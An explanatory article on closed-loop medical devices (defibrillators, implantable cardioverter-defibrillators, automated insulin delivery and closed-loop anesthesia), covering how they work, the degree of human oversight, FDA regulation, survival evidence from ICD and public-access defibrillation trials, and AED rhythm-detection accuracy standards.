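# Closed-loop medical devices that act faster than clinicians can

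## What a closed-loop medical device is and how the four kinds work

A closed-loop medical device measures something in a patient's body, works out a treatment from the measurement and delivers it without a person approving each action. It then measures again, so the effect of one action informs the next. Some hospital ventilators work this way, as do some systems for warming and cooling patients. In four kinds of device, a wrong or late action can kill quickly. Automated external defibrillators (AEDs), found in airports and schools, let a bystander shock a heart out of a fatal rhythm through pads on the chest. Implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) do a similar job from inside the body for years. Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems use software to adjust the dose from an insulin pump based on readings from a glucose sensor. Closed-loop anesthesia systems keep a surgical patient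 unconscious by adjusting the drug as the brain responds. For each kind, regulators had to decide whether a machine could give treatment that no doctor or nurse had approved at the time.

### Sensor, algorithm, actuator

*Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a nonbinding guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a closed-loop device as "a system consisting of sensors, actuators, and control algorithms". The system adjusts or maintains a physiologic variable by delivering or removing energy or a substance, using feedback from a sensor on the patient. The sensor estimates the state of the body, the algorithm turns that estimate into a decision, and an actuator, such as a pump, a valve, or a capacitor that discharges a shock, carries it out.

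The three parts can be in separate devices. In a 2013 intensive care trial, *Feasibility of fully automated closed-loop glucose control using continuous subcutaneous glucose measurements*, the sensor was a glucose monitor under the skin of the abdomen or upper arm, the algorithm ran on a laptop, and two syringe pumps handled delivery.

The word "physiologic" in FDA's title distinguishes these devices from the many pieces of hospital equipment whose loops regulate only the equipment. The review *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* gives the example of a ventilator that holds the oxygen fraction in its gas at a value the clinician has chosen. The clinician still decides how much oxygen the patient needs. A physiologic loop takes its reading from the patient and adjusts the dose in response. A person usually still sets the goal, and *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical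 trials for medical devices* describes these devices as working toward a response that the user has set.

FDA argues that closed-loop devices can make treatment more consistent, reduce clinicians' workload, and act faster than manual control, which is sometimes too slow. Its main concern is that a device could deliver too much or too little treatment.

The guidance's list of examples includes anesthesia machines, ventilators, systems that give fluids or drugs to hold blood pressure, automatic insulin delivery and temperature control, but not defibrillators. Parts of its advice may apply to active implants, for which its examples are neurostimulators and pacemakers, but additional considerations for these devices, such as long-term use, are outside its scope. The list is open-ended, and an ICD arguably fits the definition, since it reads the heart, delivers energy and changes the rhythm. One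 likely reason for the omission is that the guidance grew out of a 2015 workshop on devices for critical care. Another is that a defibrillator does a different sort of job.

### Acting on an event, or holding a level

A defibrillator rarely treats the patient. When its algorithm's criteria for an event are met, it delivers one large, discrete treatment. An insulin or anesthesia system instead makes small adjustments continually to hold a variable near a target, much as cruise control holds a car's speed.

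Devices that do these jobs fail in different ways. A device that responds to an event can act when it should not, or fail to act when it should. Engineers can therefore measure its sensitivity, the share of dangerous rhythms it recognizes, and its specificity, the share of harmless rhythms it leaves alone. These measures don't suit a system that regulates a level, because no single decision is plainly right or wrong, and its errors vary in size and duration. Slightly too much insulin, given repeatedly for two hours, can cause harm that none of the individual doses would have caused.

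A shock works or fails almost at once, and the device can detect which. Insulin delivered under the skin keeps acting for hours, and the glucose sensor, which measures the fluid between cells, lags some minutes behind blood glucose. The controller therefore has to predict glucose levels, because if it reacted only to the latest reading, it would keep adding insulin while earlier doses were still taking effect.

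The two jobs sometimes overlap. An ICD may deliver a burst of pacing, check the result, pace again and only then shock, which is a short feedback loop. The simplest automation of an insulin pump is a trigger that stops the pump when the sensor reading falls to a set value.

### What goes wrong in the body

The ventricles are the heart's two lower chambers, which do the pumping. In ventricular fibrillation (VF), their electrical activity becomes disordered, the muscle quivers, and blood stops moving. The person loses consciousness within seconds and dies within minutes without a shock. The shock makes nearly all the heart muscle fire at once, which gives the heart's own pacemaker a chance to take over again. A shock doesn't help a heart with no electrical activity, so an AED does not shock a flat line.

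Ventricular tachycardia (VT) is a fast but organized rhythm that starts in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. The heart has little time to fill between beats, so it pumps less blood. Some people in VT notice only a flutter, others faint, and some have no pulse. VT may stop by itself, persist, or turn into ventricular fibrillation (VF). This makes it difficult for a device, which must decide whether to treat it immediately or wait a few seconds. Fast rhythms can also start in the upper chambers or result from exercise. A shock given for one of these when no dangerous ventricular rhythm is present is called an inappropriate shock.

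Insulin lets cells take up glucose from the blood and restrains the breakdown of fat. People with type 1 diabetes make almost none and have to supply it. Too much insulin lowers blood glucose, which the brain depends on. Below about 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) people may shake and sweat, and at lower levels they can become confused, have seizures or lose consciousness, sometimes during sleep. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which over years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. When insulin is missing altogether, the body burns fat and acids build up in the blood, a life-threatening state called diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA). A blocked tube puts a pump user at risk of DKA within hours, because pumps deliver only fast-acting insulin and leave no slow reserve under the skin.

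Anesthesia can also go wrong in two directions. If it is too light, the patient may move, or wake and remember the operation, and a patient who has also had a muscle-relaxing drug cannot signal that this is happening. If it is too deep, blood pressure falls, breathing weakens or stops, and waking takes longer. A system that measures only brain signals can keep them on target while blood pressure drops as a side effect.

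### One decision cycle of each device

An AED's cycle starts when a bystander finds someone collapsed, switches the device on and sticks two pads to the person's chest. The device tells everyone to stand clear, reads the heart's electrical signal for several seconds and classifies it as shockable or not. If it is shockable, the capacitor charges. According to FDA's *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)*, a semi-automated model then prompts the user to press a button, while a fully automated one delivers the shock with no user action. Afterward, the rescuer resumes chest compressions, and after about two minutes the device analyzes the signal again.

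The patient's collapse provides much of the diagnosis. According to FDA's product record for one class of AED, the intended patient is a suspected victim of cardiac arrest who is unresponsive and not breathing normally. The federal definition, which FindLaw reproduces, covers shocks for VF and for VT without a pulse. The pads detect electrical activity but not a pulse, so the rescuer's judgment that the person is in cardiac arrest takes the place of a pulse check.

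An ICD works without such help. Its electrodes sit in or near the heart, and it times the interval between beats. When enough beats in a row, or enough within a short window, come faster than a programmed rate, the device flags a possible dangerous rhythm. It may then check whether the pattern suggests a rhythm from the upper chambers instead. If the rhythm still appears dangerous, many models try antitachycardia pacing (ATP), a short, painless burst of pacing slightly faster than the VT, meant to break the circuit that sustains it. If the device doesn't try pacing, or pacing fails, it charges for some seconds, usually checks that the rhythm is still there, and delivers a shock. It then resumes timing beats and, if the rhythm continues, repeats the treatment up to a set limit. The patient may be asleep, awake or driving throughout.

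In a typical AID system, the sensor sends a reading every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Each time, the algorithm uses the reading, the recent trend and the insulin still active from earlier doses to forecast glucose. It then raises, lowers or stops the background flow of insulin, and some systems add a larger correcting dose. Most still need the user to enter meals, because food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. If the sensor drops out, the system goes into fallback mode, the state a closed-loop device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. In this mode, a pump commonly delivers insulin at a fixed rate chosen beforehand.

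FDA's list of examples includes two forms of closed-loop anesthesia. One adjusts the inhaled anesthetic according to its concentration in the gas the patient breathes out. The other adjusts an intravenous drug according to the electroencephalogram (EEG), the brain's electrical signal. Electrodes on the forehead send the EEG to a monitor, which reduces it to a single index, commonly from 0 to 100. The algorithm compares the index with the target the anesthesia clinician has set, often around 50, and speeds up or slows the pump. The next reading reflects both the change in dose and anything the surgeon has done in the meantime. Electrical interference or a loose electrode can corrupt the signal, and then the system has to stop adjusting the pump and return control to the clinician.

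| Device | What it senses | What it delivers | How fast harm comes | Who is present | Can anyone undo the act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AED | Heart's electrical signal, through chest pads | A shock | Death within minutes in VF | A bystander or first responder; the patient is unconscious | No, though the device can look again and shock again |
| ICD | Heart's electrical signal, from electrodes in or near the heart | Pacing bursts or a shock | Minutes in VF; anywhere from minutes to never in VT | Often only the patient, who may be awake | No |
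| AID system | Glucose in the fluid under the skin | Insulin under the skin | Low glucose: minutes to hours. DKA: hours | The patient or a parent, either of whom may be asleep | No, but the pump can stop and the patient can eat sugar |
| Closed-loop anesthesia | EEG, or anesthetic in exhaled gas | Intravenous drug or gas | Minutes | An anesthesia clinician | Partly: the drug wears off, and the clinician can support breathing and blood pressure |

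### Approving, supervising, setting up

People can be involved with these devices in one of three ways. They may approve each action before the device takes it. They may supervise the device as it acts alone, with the ability to step in. Or they may only set the device up, by choosing its limits or attaching it, and then leave it to work. Strictly speaking, a clinician in the loop is a trained person who must approve or perform every treatment action.

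Ordinary anesthesia has a clinician in the loop, and closing the loop turns that clinician into a supervisor. The ICD is the clearest case of a device that a clinician only sets up. A cardiologist programs the rates and the sequence of treatments in a clinic, perhaps months before an arrhythmia, and has no part in treating it when it happens. With an insulin pump, the user's role changes over a single day, from supervising while awake to depending on an alarm at night.

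The semi-automated AED is harder to classify because a person must press a button to deliver the shock. The button lets the user make sure nobody is touching the patient, but pressing it doesn't amount to clinical approval. FDA describes public-access models as meant for laypeople with minimal training, who have no basis for judging whether the device has read the rhythm correctly. The loop therefore includes a person but no clinician.

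Supervision helps only if the supervisor has time to intervene. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), an August 2026 talk by Heather Agler, a deputy office director at FDA, places these devices on a scale from full human control to full autonomy. Among the risks it lists is that a machine's error may take effect before the user can interrupt it. The ICD is a clear example, because it can deliver a shock well under a minute after it first detects a possible arrhythmia. An anesthetic infusion drifts slowly enough for an alert person to catch it, but the person may not stay alert, and FDA's guidance warns that users may come to over-trust the automation. The hoped-for benefit, according to the review *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, is that closed loops relieve clinicians of "high-attention, low-complexity tasks" and free them for harder decisions.

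### Routes to market and recalls

The evidence a US manufacturer must provide depends on the device's risk class, and FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* sets out three. Class I carries the least risk and class II a moderate one, while class III covers devices that sustain life, are implanted, or present a potentially unreasonable risk of injury. Most class II devices need 510(k) clearance, for which the maker shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A new type of device with no predecessor, but with risks that FDA can control by less strict means, may take the De Novo route, and later products can then cite it as their predecessor. Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA), the strictest route, which requires scientific evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. AEDs are in class III, and FDA's *Effective Date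 of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillator Systems* (2015) ordered their makers to file for PMA. Agler notes that a class II device may need a PMA once a company adds autonomy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) puts closed-loop systems and AEDs in its top class, also called III, under one rule, and active implants in the same class under another. Recall classes run in the opposite direction from risk classes, so class I is the most serious. FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* defines class I as a reasonable chance of serious health problems or death, class II as a temporary or reversible problem or a slight chance of a serious one, and class III as unlikely to cause any harm. A recall doesn't always remove the product from use. It can mean a repair, a new label or a change of settings,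 and a recalled implant often stays in place because removing it may be riskier.

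## How long the body can wait: the case for shocks without a clinician

The case for letting a defibrillator give a shock that no clinician has approved is an argument about time. It runs like this:

1. VF kills within minutes.
2. An electric shock ends VF.
3. No clinician can arrive soon enough to give the shock.
4. A machine can tell VF from other heart rhythms.
5. So the machine should act alone.

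Whether a machine can recognize VF is judged against test standards and has its own body of evidence. The other claims concern how long the body can survive without a shock, how far away help is, and how quickly an ambulance can arrive. The argument also assumes that patients live longer once VF ends, without which ending it is of little value. Most of the evidence against a simple reading of the argument concerns that assumption.

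### Survival by the minute

Cell injury begins 60 to 90 seconds after blood stops flowing, according to the review *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. Irreversible brain damage speeds up after about four minutes if nobody starts cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and rescue breaths that keep a little blood moving.

In 1993 researchers in King County, Washington, turned this decline into a formula. They took 1,667 people with heart disease who had collapsed in VF before an ambulance crew reached them, and fitted a straight line to three delays, each in minutes from collapse:

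Survival (%) = 67 − 2.3 × (minutes to CPR) − 1.1 × (minutes to shock) − 2.1 × (minutes to advanced care)

Advanced care means the drugs and airway treatment that paramedics bring. The 67 is the percentage of patients the formula predicts will survive if all three treatments begin at the instant of collapse. With no treatment, predicted survival falls by 5.5 percentage points a minute, the sum of the three numbers.

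In the first scenario, nobody helps until a crew arrives and starts all treatment at once. In the second, a bystander starts CPR after one minute and paramedics take over at ten minutes, so only the time of the shock varies.

| Shock given after | Nobody helps until a crew does everything | CPR at 1 minute, paramedics at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50.5% | 40.4% |
| 6 minutes | 34% | 37.1% |
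| 10 minutes | 12% | 32.7% |

The left column starts higher because it assumes paramedics arrive at three minutes, which is rare. Most of its steep fall comes from delays to everything other than the shock, though people usually have that fall in mind when they say that each minute without a defibrillator means more deaths. With CPR under way and the paramedics' arrival time fixed, giving the shock at three minutes instead of ten raises survival by fewer than eight percentage points.

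The formula is crude because it predicts negative survival after about 12 minutes without help, and a straight line can't show whether early minutes matter more than late ones. *Estimating effectiveness of cardiac arrest interventions* (1997) added 205 cases from a southwestern US city to a series of 1,667 from a northwestern county, apparently the same King County patients, and used a curve that cannot drop below zero. A version of this model with only the times to CPR and to the shock predicted survival about as well as one that also included the patient's age.

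In newer data, survival after an early shock is higher, but it falls with delay at a similar rate. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, studied 3,723 people in the Netherlands who collapsed in VF in front of a witness between 2011 and 2019. Of those shocked within six minutes of the emergency call, 70% left the hospital alive, compared with 33% of those who waited ten minutes or more. Each extra minute lowered the chance of survival by about 6% in relative terms, after adjustment for age, sex, early CPR and type of location.

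That 33% is close to the value in the bottom right cell of the table, and 84% of the Dutch patients had CPR before the ambulance crew arrived. The match is partly luck, since the Dutch times start at the emergency call and the group includes much longer waits. No researcher can assign people to a slow shock, so all of these figures are observational, and people who get a fast shock may differ from those who wait longer in ways that no adjustment removes. Still, the decline appears across decades and countries, and it has a simple physical explanation.

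### What a shock does to the heart

In the Dutch data, the first shock ended VF for at least five seconds in 87% of patients whose collapse the ambulance crew did not witness. The rate was about 95% for shocks given in the first two minutes after the call and 75% for those given after more than 16 minutes. Delay therefore lowers the chance that a shock will end VF, but more slowly than it lowers the chance of survival.

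A shock can end VF without restarting the heart. Five seconds after the first shock, only 28% of these patients had an organized rhythm, and 60% had a flat line. Many recovered from the flat line, with 62% having a lasting pulse before transport and half surviving to leave the hospital. Stieglis and colleagues point to the heart muscle's energy supply, which VF drains and which usually takes several minutes of CPR to rebuild. Someone therefore needs to continue chest compressions after an AED delivers its shock.

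An early shock helps here too. Among patients whose VF began in front of an ambulance crew and who were shocked within two minutes, 62% had an organized rhythm five seconds after the shock. An ICD shocks even sooner, usually before the heart muscle has run short of energy.

### Who can get there in time

Striking evidence comes from casinos, where cameras and guards cover almost every square meter. *Outcomes of rapid defibrillation by security officers after cardiac arrest in casinos* (Valenzuela, Roe and colleagues, 2000) describes 105 people in VF whom security officers treated with AEDs. On average, the first shock came 4.4 minutes after collapse and paramedics arrived at 9.8 minutes. Of the 105, 53% survived to leave the hospital. Among those whose collapse someone saw, survival was 74% if the shock came within three minutes and 49% if it came later. The study had no control group, but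 a paramedic's shock at ten minutes would have come too late for many of these people.

Hallstrom, Ornato and colleagues (2004) then ran a randomized trial, reported in *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. They recruited 993 sites or groups of sites in the United States and Canada, mostly places like shopping centers and recreation facilities, with some apartment complexes. They trained lay volunteers in CPR alone at half the sites, and in CPR and AED use at the other half. Each site had to be able to bring a device to a victim within three minutes.

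Over an average of 21.5 months, 30 of 128 people with a definite cardiac arrest survived at the AED sites, against 15 of 107 at the CPR-only sites. The investigators compared the number of survivors, not the survival rate, because volunteers with an AED might report more arrests, which would distort the rate. The ratio of survivors was 2.0 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 3.77), so the true effect could be anything from a slight increase to a nearly fourfold one. No volunteer gave an inappropriate shock.

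The doubling deserves some caution. The AED sites also had more volunteers, about 23 per site against 18, although victims were about as likely to receive bystander CPR in both groups. With AEDs, the first reading of the heart's rhythm came less than three minutes earlier on average, at 6.0 minutes after the call rather than 8.7. The 1,600 AEDs produced 15 additional survivors over that period, or one for about every 190 years that a single device was in place.

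Residential sites had 28% of the arrests in which anyone attempted resuscitation, but only one survivor in each group. Hallstrom and colleagues suspected that people were slow to recognize the arrests and to mobilize volunteers. This is a serious limit, because most arrests happen at home. In the 2025 figures from CARES (2026), a US registry of cardiac arrests outside hospitals, 71.5% of about 140,000 arrests happened there. Only 18.4% of all patients had a shockable rhythm when someone first checked, and 29% of those survived, against 6.4% of the rest. Delay explains part of the low share of shockable rhythms, because VF can decay into a flat line before help comes, but many arrests never involve VF.

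In the same registry, CARES, bystanders gave the first shock to only 5.8% of the patients who received any shock before reaching the hospital. Among patients whose rhythm was shockable at first check, 47% survived if a bystander shocked first, 28% if a first responder such as a police officer or firefighter did, and 27% if an ambulance crew did. These figures are unadjusted, and people shocked by a bystander have usually collapsed in public in front of others, which itself improves the odds of survival.

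International comparisons suggest that survival also depends on the people around the device. Among bystander-witnessed arrests that began with a shockable rhythm, CARES reports 33.2% survival in the US for 2025. In the Australian state of Victoria, the rate reached a record 44% in 2024/25, according to Ambulance Victoria's *VACAR Annual Report 2024 2025* (2026). Victoria alerts volunteers through a smartphone app, and Tofte Gregers, Nehme and colleagues (2025) found survival there 37% more likely, after risk adjustment, when an alerted volunteer arrived before the ambulance. Among all adult arrests that ambulance crews treat, survival in the United States and Europe averages 10.2%, according to the American Heart Association's *2025 International Consensus on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and ECC Science Treatment* (2025). Resuscitation guidelines from October 2025 still pair early CPR with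 early defibrillation, and Stieglis and colleagues propose that emergency services aim to deliver the first shock within six minutes of the call.

This evidence shows that a clinician usually arrives too late, but a layperson can arrive in time if they don't have to read a heart tracing. That justifies an AED that makes the diagnosis and leaves a person to press the button. It doesn't require a machine that acts with nobody present.

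The argument for full autonomy is stronger for people who collapse alone. In the CARES figures, nobody witnessed 49.5% of the arrests, and only 4.3% of those people survived. An AED can't help someone who arrests while asleep with nobody there to use it, but an ICD is already implanted.

### What the FDA accepted in 1985

Surgeons at Johns Hopkins first implanted an automatic defibrillator in a patient in 1980, and the FDA approved the device in October 1985, before anyone had run a randomized trial of it. The evidence was mainly recordings of the device detecting and ending dangerous rhythms, including some that doctors had provoked in the hospital, and series of patients who seemed to be dying less often than expected. In one such series, from 1983, the device's inventor Michel Mirowski and his colleagues followed 52 survivors of cardiac arrest and estimated, without a control group, that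 the device had roughly halved deaths.

The approval covered essentially only people who had survived a cardiac arrest or had dangerous VT that drugs did not control. The FDA's reasoning holds up fairly well for this group. VF outside a hospital is nearly always fatal without treatment, so a device that ends it has very probably saved a life, at least for that day. The reasoning is weaker for VT, which may stop by itself, so a count of successful shocks overstates the lives saved.

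This gap lasted 12 years. When NHLBI, the US government's heart research institute, announced the result of the first large randomized trial in 1997, its director Claude Lenfant said that doctors had long known the devices stopped arrhythmias but not whether they improved overall survival.

The FDA first approved ICDs on proof that they ended an arrhythmia. For less sick patients, who had never had an arrest, it wanted proof that the device reduced deaths from any cause. In 1996 it extended the approved use to certain heart attack survivors after MADIT, a randomized trial of 196 patients in which 15 died with an ICD and 39 without one. It widened the use again in 2002 after the larger MADIT-II trial.

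### The survival trials

The 1997 trial, AVID (Antiarrhythmics Versus Implantable Defibrillators; Yusuf 1997), assigned 1,016 people who had survived VF or severe VT to an ICD or to a drug, mostly amiodarone. After three years, 75.4% of the ICD group were alive, against 64.1% of the drug group, or one extra survivor for about every nine people who received an ICD. The relative reduction in deaths was 31%, with a margin of 21 points either way. Because everyone in the comparison group took a drug, the trial can't show how an ICD compares with no treatment.

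Two trials then enrolled people who had not had a dangerous arrhythmia but whose hearts pumped weakly. Doctors measure this by ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, which is normally above 50%. MADIT-II (2002) enrolled 1,232 people with a past heart attack and an ejection fraction of 30% or less. SCD-HeFT (2005) enrolled 2,521 people with heart failure and an ejection fraction of 35% or less, and compared amiodarone, a placebo and a shock-only ICD. Amiodarone did no better than the placebo, while the ICD lowered the death rate by 7.2 percentage points over five years. Medicare widened its coverage of ICDs in 2005.

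The table also includes two trials that found no clear gain in survival. A hazard ratio of 0.69 means that the death rate was 31% lower in the ICD group than in the comparison group, and a ratio above 1 means that it was higher.

| Trial | Patients | Deaths without ICD | Deaths with ICD | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | Survivors of VF or severe VT | 35.9% at 3 years | 24.6% at 3 years | 31% fewer deaths |
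| MADIT-II | Past heart attack, weak heart | 19.8% over about 20 months | 14.2% | Hazard ratio 0.69 |
| SCD-HeFT | Heart failure of any cause | 29% over about 4 years | 22% | Hazard ratio 0.77 |
| DINAMIT | 6 to 40 days after a heart attack | 17.0% over about 30 months | 18.7% | Hazard ratio 1.08, not significant |
| DANISH | Heart failure without coronary disease | 23.4% over about 5.6 years | 21.6% | Hazard ratio 0.87, not significant |

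In MADIT-II, doctors had to implant about 18 ICDs to prevent one death over 20 months. The other 17 patients either didn't need the device in that time or died anyway, and all of them risked needless shocks.

### Trials that complicate the argument

Sudden death is especially common in the first weeks after a heart attack, but in the 2004 DINAMIT trial, ICDs implanted during that period did not reduce total deaths. The trial enrolled 674 patients who had a weak heart and signs of disturbed nervous control of the heartbeat. Twelve people died of an arrhythmia in the ICD group and 29 in the control group, but 50 people in the ICD group died of something else, against 29 controls.

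DANISH (2016) tested implantable defibrillators (ICDs) in 1,116 people whose heart failure did not come from blocked coronary arteries. Sudden cardiac death was about half as common with an ICD (4.3% versus 8.2%), but total deaths were similar in both groups, though younger patients appeared to benefit. More than half of each group also had a pacemaker that coordinates the ventricles, which lowers mortality by itself. European cardiology guidelines have since weakened their recommendation of ICDs for this kind of heart failure.

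In DANISH, total deaths were 13% lower with an ICD, with a confidence interval from a 32% reduction to a 12% increase. Sudden deaths made up 46 of the 131 deaths in the control group, or 35%, so a device that prevented half of them and changed nothing else would lower total deaths by about 17%. The trial is therefore compatible with an ICD that works as designed in patients who mostly die of other causes.

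The Home AED trial (2008) shows the same difficulty without surgery. It enrolled 7,001 people who had survived a heart attack in the front wall of the heart. About half received an AED at home, and a spouse or companion was trained to use it. In the other households, the companion learned to call for help and start CPR. After about three years, 6.4% of the AED group and 6.5% of the control group had died. Only 160 of the 450 deaths were sudden and caused by a fast arrhythmia. Of those, 117 happened at home, and 58 of the deaths at home were witnessed. Companions and others used the AEDs on 32 people, 14 of whom received an appropriate shock, and four of those 14 survived. The AEDs appear to have worked, but shockable arrests with a helper in the house were too rare for them to change the overall result.

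### Why a correct shock may not lengthen life

The most common reason is that the patient soon dies of something else. *Causes of Death in the AVID Trial* (1999) reports that the ICD reduced deaths from arrhythmia but had little or no effect on other cardiac deaths. A shock resets the rhythm but doesn't repair the scarred or failing muscle. If VF arises because the heart is already failing, the shock may prevent a sudden death only for the patient to die of pump failure some weeks later. This is one interpretation of DINAMIT, where the arrhythmia may have been a sign of a worsening heart more often than a separate electrical problem.

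The device itself may also do harm. Implantation can cause infection or bleeding, shocks may injure heart muscle, and constant pacing from the right ventricle can make heart failure worse. In MADIT-II, 19.9% of the ICD group were hospitalized with heart failure, compared with 14.9% of the control group. Some of that excess may arise because people who survive an arrhythmia live long enough for their hearts to fail. The trials can't fully separate these explanations.

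Some correct shocks also treat a rhythm that would have stopped on its own. In trials, ICDs treat more arrhythmias than there are sudden deaths among similar patients without one, so not every appropriate shock saves a life.

Finally, drugs now prevent many of the arrhythmias that an ICD would otherwise have to treat. Shen and colleagues pooled 12 heart failure trials with about 40,000 patients in 2017 and found that the rate of sudden death had fallen by 44% over roughly two decades. MADIT-II and SCD-HeFT enrolled their patients before several of today's drugs existed, so the benefit of an ICD for a present-day patient is uncertain. PROFID EHRA, a European trial, was designed to test whether leaving out the ICD is no worse, by assigning about 3,600 people with a past heart attack and an ejection fraction of 35% or less to current drugs with or without an ICD.

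## How accurate an external defibrillator must be before anyone may use it

Someone who cannot read a heart tracing can safely give a shock only if the machine can distinguish VF from the rhythms that need no shock. In 1997, Richard Kerber and colleagues set numerical goals for this accuracy in a statement for the American Heart Association (AHA). Manufacturers still test AEDs against those goals, and FDA reviews the results when deciding whether to approve a model.

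### From a heart signal to a decision

An AED works from a single signal, the voltage between two pads on the chest. A normal rhythm produces narrow spikes at a steady rate, with nearly flat stretches between them. VF produces continuous, irregular waves with no flat stretches. In asystole, or flat line, the signal barely moves. The software tells these patterns apart by features such as the rate, height and regularity of the waves. Designs differ, but a typical AED classifies several segments of a few seconds each and advises a shock only if it classifies most of them, for example two out of three, as shockable.

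Loma-Osorio, Nuñez and colleagues (2018), in *The Girona Territori Cardioprotegit Project*, examined 188 recordings from a public AED program in the Spanish province of Girona. The devices took an average of 4 seconds to identify a shockable rhythm and 8 seconds to identify a non-shockable one.

Wave height causes much of the difficulty. As the heart muscle runs out of energy, "coarse" VF, with waves taller than 0.2 millivolts, shrinks into "fine" VF and finally into a flat line. The software treats signals below a set cutoff as flat, and the Girona devices used 0.08 millivolts. A higher cutoff misses more fine VF, while a lower one makes the software more likely to mistake small waves from other sources for VF. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man whose AED also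 used 0.08 millivolts. His heart's upper chambers were fibrillating and his ventricles were beating only slowly. When the ventricular beats paused, only the small waves from the upper chambers remained, and the AED classified them as VF and gave a shock.

Chest compressions also distort the signal. A simple filter can't remove the distortion because, as *A Reliable Method for Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* explains, it changes from moment to moment and overlaps in frequency with the heart rhythms. Rescuers therefore stop compressions every two minutes so the device can analyze the rhythm, although each pause lowers the chance that a shock will work.

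### The 1997 goals

Kerber and colleagues set a goal and a minimum number of test recordings for each kind of rhythm. The table shows the goals beside the results for two product families. The Powerheart figures come from FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018) and cover 4,878 analyses during real rescue attempts between 1999 and 2016. The manufacturer gathered those recordings, so they aren't a random sample. The Defibtech figures come from tests on stored recordings, reported in an FDA review that the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *Lifeline/ReviveR DDU-100* (2018).

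| Rhythm | Right decision | Minimum recordings | Goal | Lower confidence limit | Powerheart, in rescues | Defibtech, stored recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse VF | Shock | 200 | Over 90% | 87% | Over 93% | Over 97% |
| Rapid VT | Shock | 50 | Over 75% | 67% | Over 97% | Over 98% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | 100 | Over 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Flat line | No shock | 100 | Over 95% | 92% | Over 99% | 100% |
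| Other harmless rhythms | No shock | 30 | Over 95% | 88% | Over 96% | Over 99% |
| Fine VF | None set | 25 | Report only | None | 56% | Over 90% |

The minimum sample sizes prevent a manufacturer from claiming 90% sensitivity after a lucky result on ten recordings. If an AED recognizes exactly 180 of 200 cases of coarse VF, the tester can be 90% confident that its true rate is at least about 87%, which is the limit in the table.

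Three experts must agree on what each test recording shows, according to *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* (2010) by Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar, who all worked at FDA. They add that the recordings contain no interference from movement or other equipment, which makes the test easier than a rescue. The US and international standards bodies use the same recommendations, and the international standard for defibrillators is IEC 60601-2-4. FDA requires no performance standard for AEDs, according to the Defibtech review, so in the United States the goals are a benchmark for reviewers, not a legal minimum.

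### Why the goals are stricter about needless shocks

An AED can miss almost one in ten cases of coarse VF and still meet its goal, but it must advise a shock for fewer than one in a hundred normal rhythms. Krauthamer and colleagues explain that a needless shock could disrupt a normal rhythm and even start VF.

Missing VF usually does less harm, because the AED analyzes the rhythm again after two minutes of CPR. Under the King County formula, a two-minute delay in the shock lowers survival by about two percentage points if everything else happens on time. This reasoning is weaker for fine VF, which the software may miss in every analysis.

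The looser goals probably also reflect how much harm an error would do. A needless shock to a patient with a flat line interrupts compressions but can't disrupt a working rhythm, and some people in rapid VT still have a pulse.

For a person already in cardiac arrest, though, the main concern is a missed shock. FDA's Powerheart summary ranks the device's possible harms by seriousness, with failure to identify a shockable rhythm first and shocking a heart that still has a pulse seventh. Loma-Osorio and colleagues want manufacturers to make AEDs more sensitive to fine VF, and suggest that shocking might even be right when the device detects a flat line. The strict goal for normal rhythm mainly protects people who are not in cardiac arrest, so its value depends on how often bystanders attach an AED to such people.

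### How many advised shocks are wrong

Sensitivity and specificity don't give the chance that an advised shock is a mistake. That also depends on how common shockable rhythms are among the people who get the pads:

Wrong share of advised shocks = (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) ÷ [(1 − specificity) × (1 − p) + sensitivity × p]

Krauthamer and colleagues work through an example of an automated external defibrillator (AED) with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. They assume that 23% of patients have a shockable rhythm, a figure from adults who had cardiac arrests in hospital. Out of 1,000 such patients, the AED advises a shock for 207 of the 230 with a shockable rhythm and for about 8 of the other 770. About 3.6% of the advised shocks are therefore wrong.

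Outside hospitals, p is lower. In the 2025 US registry figures, 18.4% of patients had a shockable rhythm at the first check, which raises the wrong share to 4.7%. If bystanders attached AEDs to anyone who slumped over, including people who had fainted, had a seizure or drunk too much, the shockable share might fall to 5% or 1%, two values chosen only for illustration. The table keeps sensitivity at 90%.

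| People with a shockable rhythm | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.4% (treated cardiac arrests) | 20% wrong | 5% wrong | 0.5% wrong |
| 5% | 51% wrong | 17% wrong | 2% wrong |
| 1% | 85% wrong | 52% wrong | 10% wrong |

The needless shocks in the bottom row would also do more damage, because most people who get them have a beating heart, while most people who get one in the top row are already in cardiac arrest.

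An AED that only just met the 1997 goals would be unsafe if someone attached it to everyone. Real devices do better, but the evidence can't show how much better. The Powerheart made no errors in 428 recordings of normal rhythm, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. At that rate, if only 1% of people had shockable rhythms, more than four in ten advised shocks would be wrong.

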